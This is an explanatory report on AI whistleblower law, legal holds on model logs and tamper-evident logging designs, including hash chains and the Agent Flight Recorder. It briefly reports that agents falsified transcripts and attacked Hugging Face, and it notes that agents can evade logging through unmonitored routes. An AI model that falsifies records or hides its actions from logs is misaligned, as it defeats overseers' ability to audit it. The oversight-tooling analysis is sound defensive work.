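California's SB 53 has the most specific rules for AI developers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains a retired model's storage may be the first to see a problem but may not qualify for this protection.

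A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern a violation of the state's frontier AI rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, the threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

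Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The section, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, contains no duty to preserve the records concerned. A developer could therefore meet the update requirement even if the logs were deleted two weeks before the first update.

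Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still considers the protection for internal reports a step forward. This protection is particularly useful for saving records because someone inside the company can stop a deletion faster than any regulator can.

In the EU, the main law is the Whistleblower Directive of 2019. Article 87 of the AI Act has applied it to reports of infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. They must also keep a record of every report they receive, but this duty covers only the report, not the logs it describes. Because the EU postponed its high-risk rules, a CV-screening tool that keeps no logs doesn't yet infringe them.

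The directive gives someone who copies files more protection than American law does. It protects people from liability for how they obtained the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Its preamble mentions workers who copy documents or remove them from the premises in breach of their contracts. The worker must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it.

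Going public is riskier. One of the EU conditions for protection, as summarised in an appendix to OpenAI's policy, is a reasonable belief that evidence "may be concealed or destroyed" if the person went to an authority. An approaching deletion date might satisfy this condition. But a worker who went to a newspaper when a regulator could have stopped the deletion in time might lose protection.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have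 to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to managers, regulators or Congress, and would bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to punish protected reports. It does not require anyone to preserve records. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes several other gaps in the bill. AIWI is a nonprofit that helps AI insiders and supports the bill.

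Three of the gaps matter a great deal for records. The bill doesn't expressly protect someone who refuses an order, so an engineer who declined to run a deletion job might have no claim under it. It also doesn't clearly protect outside evaluators, such as the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, because they don't work for the developer. Finally, it protects reports of a danger only where the company has failed to respond appropriately, and Gitau and colleagues fear that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. That defence should be much weaker if the employer deleted the relevant logs after receiving the report.

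The last protection comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to companies listed on a stock exchange. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for going to regulators, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

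A model's faults concern the SEC only if they bear on a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors about how well the model worked. Rule 21F-17 bars an employer from silencing a whistleblower, but it doesn't require the employer to keep any records.

| Law | Whom it protects | Must the employer preserve the records concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Staff who handle critical safety risks at frontier developers | No |
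| EU Whistleblower Directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors and others who report breaches of EU law | Only its record of the report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone who contacts the SEC about a possible securities violation | No |

### When deletion becomes a crime

A duty to preserve records can come from section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct or influence a federal agency's investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors don't need to show that an investigation was already open, because the section also covers destruction in contemplation of one.

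Whether deleting logs is a crime depends on intent. A developer that deletes every customer's logs after 30 days commits no offence by following that schedule, but a manager who reads a whistleblower's report and brings forward the deletion of one model's logs to keep them from a federal regulator could well be committing one.

A manager who reads the report, knows the logs will expire on Saturday and does nothing would be hard to prosecute. A prosecutor would have to prove that the manager wanted to obstruct an investigation and persuade a court that letting an automatic deletion job run counts as destroying a record. Section 1519 is also limited to matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so a purely Californian investigation would depend on state law.

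### When a report should trigger a legal hold

The civil duty to preserve records, which Rule 37(e) enforces with penalties, begins earlier and doesn't require bad intent. It is hard to say whether one employee's report is enough to make a company expect a lawsuit.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, one of the decisions the publishers cite against OpenAI, Laura Zubulake accused the bank of discrimination. The judge decided that the bank's duty to preserve evidence began about four months before she filed her official complaint. By then, almost everyone involved with her recognised that she might sue. But the judge added that one or two employees thinking about a possible lawsuit doesn't usually create a duty for the whole firm.

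An employee's vague worry that a retired model "seemed off" probably doesn't oblige an AI developer to keep records. A duty is much more likely to arise if the employee's report names injured people, a law the company may have broken and the records that would prove it, or if the company learns that the employee has contacted a regulator. If the company then disciplines the employee, it should expect a retaliation claim and keep the report, the emails about it and the employee's performance reviews. It may also need the model's logs, since the claim could depend on whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

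Waiting until a lawsuit looks likely before preserving records works badly for logs that will be deleted in two weeks, though it makes sense for a paper archive that will still exist next year. A company can pause deletion of the files named in a whistleblower's report before deciding whether the report is right, and a short pause is much less burdensome than a full legal hold.

### What the developers have published

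In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it expanded the document from three pages to 13. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive of any frontier developer. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI also promises not to punish anyone for refusing to take part in misconduct, which is more than the federal bill would guarantee. But AIWI points out that a company policy doesn't normally give employees rights they can enforce in court.

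How OpenAI classifies a report may affect what happens to the evidence. If it treats the report as misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. If it treats the report as an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may send the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation", and its description of the review includes no step for collecting documents. A safety report could therefore lead to less evidence being preserved than a misconduct report. The policy doesn't name anyone who may suspend deletion in either case.

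Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its main safety commitments. Other policies, which were not public, cover other misconduct. Outside evaluators also seem able to use Anthropic's channel, which would fill one of the gaps in the federal bill, at least for internal reports.

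| Developer | Whistleblowing policy | Who may suspend deletion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy public | The policy names nobody |
| Anthropic | Public only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Its data retention pages name nobody |
| xAI | Exists, but not public in January 2026 | Outsiders can't tell |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Not public in January 2026 | Outsiders can't tell |
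| Z.ai | Preferred not to answer in a 2025 survey | Outsiders can't tell |

The answers from xAI and Z.ai come from *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models encourages companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the code gives this as an example of a healthy risk culture. The example does not cover saving evidence.

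A contract can discourage employees from speaking up even when a policy encourages it. In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain began protesting a clause that bars them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive promised not to enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifetime part for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Even so, an employee with twelve days to save a log could easily spend a week of that time finding out whether the clause is valid.

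### An invented case with twelve days left

In this invented case, a Californian developer has retired a model that sorted patients' messages for hospitals. The model scored each message for how likely it was to be non-urgent, and nurses read the highest-scoring messages last. An engineer finds 200 messages with scores of about 0.95 that hospitals have since checked. Only 160 of them (80%) were non-urgent, compared with the roughly 95% expected from a well-calibrated model.

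She reports this on a Monday. An automatic job will delete the model's logs twelve days later, on a Saturday. The developer has a policy worded like OpenAI's.

| Day | What happens | Does the deletion stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | The engineer uses the internal channel and names the logs and their deletion date | No |
| 2, Wednesday | Compliance acknowledges the report, within the promised two business days | No |
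| 4, Friday | Compliance classes it as an AI safety concern and asks experts for advice | No |
| 7, Monday | The legal team decides that injured patients may sue, and emails staff a legal hold | No; nobody tells the team that runs the deletion job |
| 8, Tuesday | The engineer calls the attorney general's hotline | No |
| 11, Friday | The attorney general's office asks the developer to preserve the logs, and the lawyers have the job switched off | Yes |
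| 12, Saturday | The job would have run | The logs survive |
| 30, Wednesday | The company's first progress update is due | Not applicable |

The internal channel works as promised but preserves no records. Compliance could have asked the storage team to pause deletion on day 2, but the policy gives it no explicit power to order a pause. The legal team does have that power, but it mistakenly treats a legal hold as an instruction to staff. An email asking them to keep their files does not stop the software scheduled to delete the evidence.

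The call to the hotline doesn't stop the deletion either, because the developer may not even know about it. An official has to read the report, understand the deadline and contact the company, and it is optimistic to expect that within three days. If the letter had arrived on day 20, the logs would have been gone for more than a week. Probably nobody would have committed a crime, since nobody meant to obstruct anything. The developer could still face civil penalties, because on day 7 its own lawyers had expected lawsuits.

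SB 53 might not protect this engineer. She has found 40 urgent messages that nurses read late. Even if every patient suffered serious injury, that is fewer than 50 people, and each delay was a separate event. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, may cover her if she reasonably believes the developer broke a law, such as a rule on medical devices.

She also has to decide how early to go outside the company. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reports are more dangerous, because most employees may report internally first. But AIWI also warns that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, don't protect people who report to their employer but not to the SEC. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer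 before escalating a serious concern. With twelve days left, she should do that on the first day and tell the lawyer the deletion date.

### The employer's side

The engineer could also be wrong. Suppose the model gave scores of about 0.95 to 20,000 messages in the same period. Even if the scores were accurate, about 1,000 of those messages would have been urgent. The hospitals may have checked only 200 messages, mostly after patients complained, in which case 40 errors would be unsurprising. To find out, the developer would need to take a random sample from the logs and ask the hospitals what happened to those patients, so the logs the engineer wanted to save could also clear the company if the scores were accurate.

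Privacy is a better reason for caution. The logs contain what patients wrote about their health, and the developer may have promised the hospitals to delete them. If every report automatically paused the deletion of every log, one employee could keep private messages on file for years by filing a new report each month. The developer can reduce the intrusion by keeping only the scores, versions, dates and message codes, and the text of a random sample. It should also end the pause after a set period, perhaps 60 days, unless someone who didn't work on the model decides to extend it.

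Companies also have secrets to protect. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it bans except in legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology matters to US national security. A company can reasonably stop employees from taking logs home, where a competitor or a foreign government might get hold of them. But secrecy is not a reason to refuse to pause deletion, because a log that stays on the company's own servers reveals nothing to anyone new.

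## Technical ways to delete a log's contents and still verify it

The patients' messages in the engineer's logs were both the evidence and the privacy problem. Several recent designs try to ease that conflict by letting a developer delete a log's text on schedule while outsiders can still check that nobody has altered what remains. The designs depend on fingerprints, which are short strings of data that software calculates from longer ones.

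### How a hash chain works

Software calculates a fingerprint with a formula called a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns any input, from one word to a long transcript, into a 32-byte fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

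In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the entry in position i, h_i is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. To see why changes are detectable, suppose a log holds three of the triage model's scores as percentages. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by seven, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits. For the first score, the previous fingerprint is zero.

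| Entry | Score | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after someone changes 60 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 88 | 63 | 73 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the last two fingerprints no longer match. To hide the change, the tamperer must also replace every later fingerprint.

### Why someone else must hold a copy

Someone who controls the whole log can easily replace the later fingerprints. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own software. The same administrators control the log and the program that checks it, so the chain can catch accidental changes and tampering by people without full access, but not an administrator who rewrites the whole log.

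Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If someone removes entry 3 from the toy log, the first two entries still form an unbroken chain. A developer could hide a model's last week in service by deleting that week's entries, and the log would seem to have ended earlier.

Giving an outsider the latest fingerprint and the number of entries solves this. Anyone who had noted "three entries, 63" would detect both tricks. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recommends saving earlier fingerprints too, each with the number of entries at that point.

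Secret keys give some protection without involving an outsider. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chatbot transcripts, builds on a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that combines a hash chain with a key that keeps changing. An attacker who takes over the computer at noon can't alter the morning's entries unnoticed, because the morning's keys are gone. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) claims that its logging system, Nitro, which also changes its keys, fully prevents attackers from cutting entries off the end of the log. Changing keys helps against a hacker or an AI agent that breaks into the logging server, but it helps much less when the developer is the suspect, since the developer set up the keys and may have kept the first one.

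A customer, a regulator or a commercial timestamping service could hold the outside copy. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do on someone's behalf, would eventually use timestamps from an officially approved EU provider. EU law would then presume that the timestamped fingerprints were intact.

### Deleting the contents

If a fingerprint covers a patient's message directly, nobody can recalculate it after the developer deletes the message. Designers avoid this by using two fingerprints. The software fingerprints the message and puts the result in a short record, with details such as the time and the model version. It then fingerprints only the short records to build the chain, so the chain stays intact when the message is deleted. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) takes this approach, leaving what it calls a dangling pointer to the deleted content.

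The leftover fingerprint can still authenticate another copy. If a hospital saved the message, an investigator can fingerprint the hospital's copy and compare the result with the developer's log. This could help with Anthropic's arrangement for customer-held logs. If Anthropic kept the fingerprints, it would be hard for a customer to edit an embarrassing conversation undetected before handing it over.

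Deleting every copy of a message is difficult because old text often survives in backups. Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem. The software encrypts the contents with a different key for each interval, such as a day, and the developer destroys each key when the retention period ends. Every copy then becomes unreadable at once, provided nobody saved the key and the encryption remains unbroken.

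A legal hold then means keeping certain keys as well as the encrypted files. A developer that uses a separate key each day for each of ten model versions creates 3,650 keys a year, which take up about 117 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. A hold on one version then doesn't require preserving conversations with the other nine. But the developer has to choose these divisions in advance. If one key covers a whole day's messages, destroying it to erase one patient's message also erases everyone else's from that day.

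The short records also need an end date. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets an operator who deletes them either keep enough fingerprints to verify the rest or accept a date before which nobody can check the log. The choice is harder when entries expire at different times. In an example from *KYA* (2026), a loan application includes personal data kept for six years and a classified sanctions check kept for 25, so the final fingerprint for the whole application has to be kept for 25 years.

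### Whether the fingerprints are still personal data

The closest European guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. A blockchain is a shared log that many computers copy so that no single operator can rewrite it.

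The board warned in its April 2025 draft that encrypted or hashed data can still be personal data, according to 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025). The final version probably keeps that warning, because a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, describes very few changes, mostly to terminology. The guidance is about blockchains, but a fingerprint in an ordinary log may also be personal data.

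One reason for the warning is that people can guess short inputs. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could fingerprint all of them almost instantly and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the software can add a secret random number to each message before fingerprinting it, and destroy the number along with the message. Nobody can then authenticate the hospital's copy unless the hospital also received the number.

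The details stored with a fingerprint may reveal more than the fingerprint does. A record with an account number, an exact time and the name of a cancer clinic could identify a patient even after the message is deleted, so the GDPR's storage limits would still apply to it. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* notes that logging is itself data processing under the GDPR, so a log of fingerprints needs its own justification. A developer that hopes to treat old records as anonymous should also read the EDPB's new anonymisation guidelines, which the board announced at the same session, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

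A public blockchain is a poor place to store a fingerprint of each message. *From Transactions to Records* (2026) explains that blockchains keep every confirmed transaction indefinitely by default, so the usual worry shifts from losing records too early to never being able to delete them. Publishing one fingerprint that covers many entries is much safer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends keeping unnecessary personal content out of permanent entries, though its designers say they have not fully solved confidentiality.

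### The Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner combined most of these methods in a prototype and measured how well it worked. Their software intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and records the proposed action, the safety rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any other agent that had delegated the task. When the operator turns on encryption, the software encrypts these contents and stores them apart from the short records in the chain.

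The recorder deliberately omits the model's reasoning, because it may be private and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. This omission is acceptable when an investigator only needs to find out whether anyone approved a deletion. But METR needed the agents' reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face, so a developer investigating its own models should save the reasoning too.

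In the main tests, the software closed a batch after every 100 events. It combines the events' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. To prove that one event belongs to the batch, the operator needs to supply only seven other fingerprints instead of all 99. The software then links each batch to the one before it:

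R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

M_t is the root for batch t, and R_t is the fingerprint that the software publishes on a blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches anything before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The table shows how often the software detected each kind.

| Protection | Edited event | Deleted event | Reordered events | Rival version of the log |
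|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these, plus published fingerprints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry covered it. Only the published fingerprints exposed a rival version, which is a second, internally consistent log that an operator could show to a different investigator. There were no false alarms.

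These results depend on the investigator having genuine fingerprints to compare. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that someone who takes over the computer could cut off the end of the log unless a copy exists elsewhere. An operator could also delay publishing a batch, which leaves more time to rewrite it.

The recorder added very little delay. A typical event took about 48 millionths of a second to record, but about one in 100 took around 30 thousandths of a second because the software had to close a batch. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Most of the extra space came from the more detailed format, which uses 476 bytes per event before any protection is added.

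That format also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured fields returned only that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the searches, so a real investigation would probably show a smaller advantage.

At projected prices, publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A billion events would cost about $23,000 or $69 million. Many developers don't need a blockchain. The researchers consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be simpler if both sides already trust it. They tested neither alternative. For most retired models, sending one fingerprint a day to a regulator or a major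 customer would probably be enough.

The software derives an encryption key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. A developer can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying an event's key is not enough to erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the event's key. Likewise, anyone with the master secret can recreate the batch key. A developer that wants to erase one month at a time should generate each month's key independently. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

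### Checking that the records still exist

A fingerprint survives whether or not the contents do, so it can't show that a company has kept the conversations a court ordered it to keep. *Proof-of-Retention* describes a check that depends on a "witness", which here means the set of source records needed to reproduce data that one organisation has shared with another.

Suppose a hospital shares anonymised test results for patients under 40. The witness is the set of rows behind those results. It can also include the patients' names if the contract requires the hospital to preserve that link. The check works in four steps:

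1. The hospital sends the witness to a trusted broker before sharing the results.
2. The broker generates a fixed number of random numbers, fingerprints the witness together with each one, and stores the answers. It does not keep the witness.
3. To run a check, the broker sends the hospital one unused random number.
4. The hospital fingerprints its own copy of the witness with that number. If the answer doesn't match, the hospital no longer has the same records.

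The hospital can't calculate the answers early and then delete the records, because it doesn't know the random numbers. Quarterly checks over five years would need 20 random numbers. After the last check, nobody could use this method to detect a deletion.

A similar check might have helped in the Times case, where the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted over a million chats after selecting them for the sample. A neutral broker testing those chats every month could not have prevented the deletion, but it would have found the loss within about a month.

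Each answer covers the whole witness, so lawfully erasing one patient's row makes the check fail, just as destroying everything would. Dividing the records into small batches would limit the problem. The broker also has to keep using the same versions of its file format and database software, which could be difficult over ten years, or a later check may become impossible. The researchers have not built or tested the system.

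They also suggest defining retention duties by the questions people must be able to answer from the records. A rule could require an employer to keep whatever shows which version of a hiring tool rejected an applicant and why. Such a rule would need fewer updates than a list of files because it would still apply if the tool changed. But the employer would choose which records to keep, and may prefer to keep few. The researchers accept that lists work better when nobody knows the questions in advance, as in many investigations of financial wrongdoing. The same difficulty arises with undiscovered faults in a retired model.

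### Keeping the structure longer than the contents

Tiered retention gives different parts of a log different deletion dates. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose keeping the structure of each request for the full legal period. The structure includes the model version, the documents retrieved and the filter decisions. They would keep the contents only if the system refused the request or sent it to a person for review, or if the answer became a record. Even then, the contents would expire sooner than the structure.

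By their definition, an answer becomes a record when someone stores it outside the session, sends it to a person who didn't ask for it, or relies on it. Reliance is hard to detect because the software may have no way to tell when, for example, a nurse reads an answer on a screen and acts on it. The surviving conversations would then be a biased sample, like Anthropic's flagged chats, unless the company also kept a random sample of ordinary ones.

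Darapaneni and colleagues would also save only a document's fingerprint in the log, since the document itself is already in the company's library. This works only if the library keeps old versions. Otherwise, an investigator could prove that the model had read a different version from the current one but would be unable to read that version.

The storage figures for one billion events show how much smaller the structure is:

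| What the developer keeps | Size per event | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 32 bytes | 32 gigabytes |
| Record like the Agent Flight Recorder's | 512 bytes | 512 gigabytes |
| Full contents, about 1,300 words | 8 kilobytes | 8 terabytes |

A service with a million events a day would take about 2.7 years to reach a billion. If it kept contents for 30 days and 512-byte records for ten years, it would need about 2.1 terabytes by the end of the ten years. Keeping all the contents for ten years would take about 29 terabytes, which a company that can run a large AI model can afford. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to delete ordinary chats, although agents' transcripts can be far longer.

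Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, start from a different problem. Their June paper is about proving to an insurer how an AI system caused a loss, and it includes a retention design with four parts:

- Keep only the records needed to establish the system's state, its inputs, the controls on it, what it did, and how that caused the loss.
- Set the retention period by how long people have to notify an insurer or bring a claim.
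- Replace or fingerprint the details that identify people, and restrict access to the key that links them back.
- Document the legal basis before the system goes into use, weighing the company's interest in legal claims against people's privacy.

This gives a company a better reason for its deletion date than a 30-day default. But the design could keep prompts and answers much longer than Darapaneni and colleagues would, and a privacy regulator may not accept that possible lawsuits justify keeping every conversation. The longer period is easier to defend for a hospital's triage model than for an office assistant.

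Leung and colleagues think most insurance claims can be settled without the weights, using a fixed record of the model version, settings, prompts and actions. They make an exception for disputes about the model's behaviour. Safety reviews usually involve such disputes. Anthropic corrected its explanation of the Mythos 5 incident only after running the model again.

### What a verified log cannot prove

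None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts at OpenAI. If an agent falsified a transcript before the software fingerprinted it, the chain would protect the false version from later changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that their recorder can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker takes over the computer.

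A chain also can't reveal an action that never reached the log. If an agent ran a command through a route the recorder didn't monitor, the log would pass every check with that command missing.

Nobody can recover a patient's message from its 32-byte hash. If the developer in the engineer's case had used cryptographic erasure and destroyed the keys that Saturday, reviewers could still have confirmed that the model gave 200 messages scores of about 0.95 and that nobody had changed those scores since. But they would have needed the hospitals' copies of the messages to find out which symptoms the model had missed. Without those copies, they could not have read the messages or run them through the model again, even if the developer had kept the weights.
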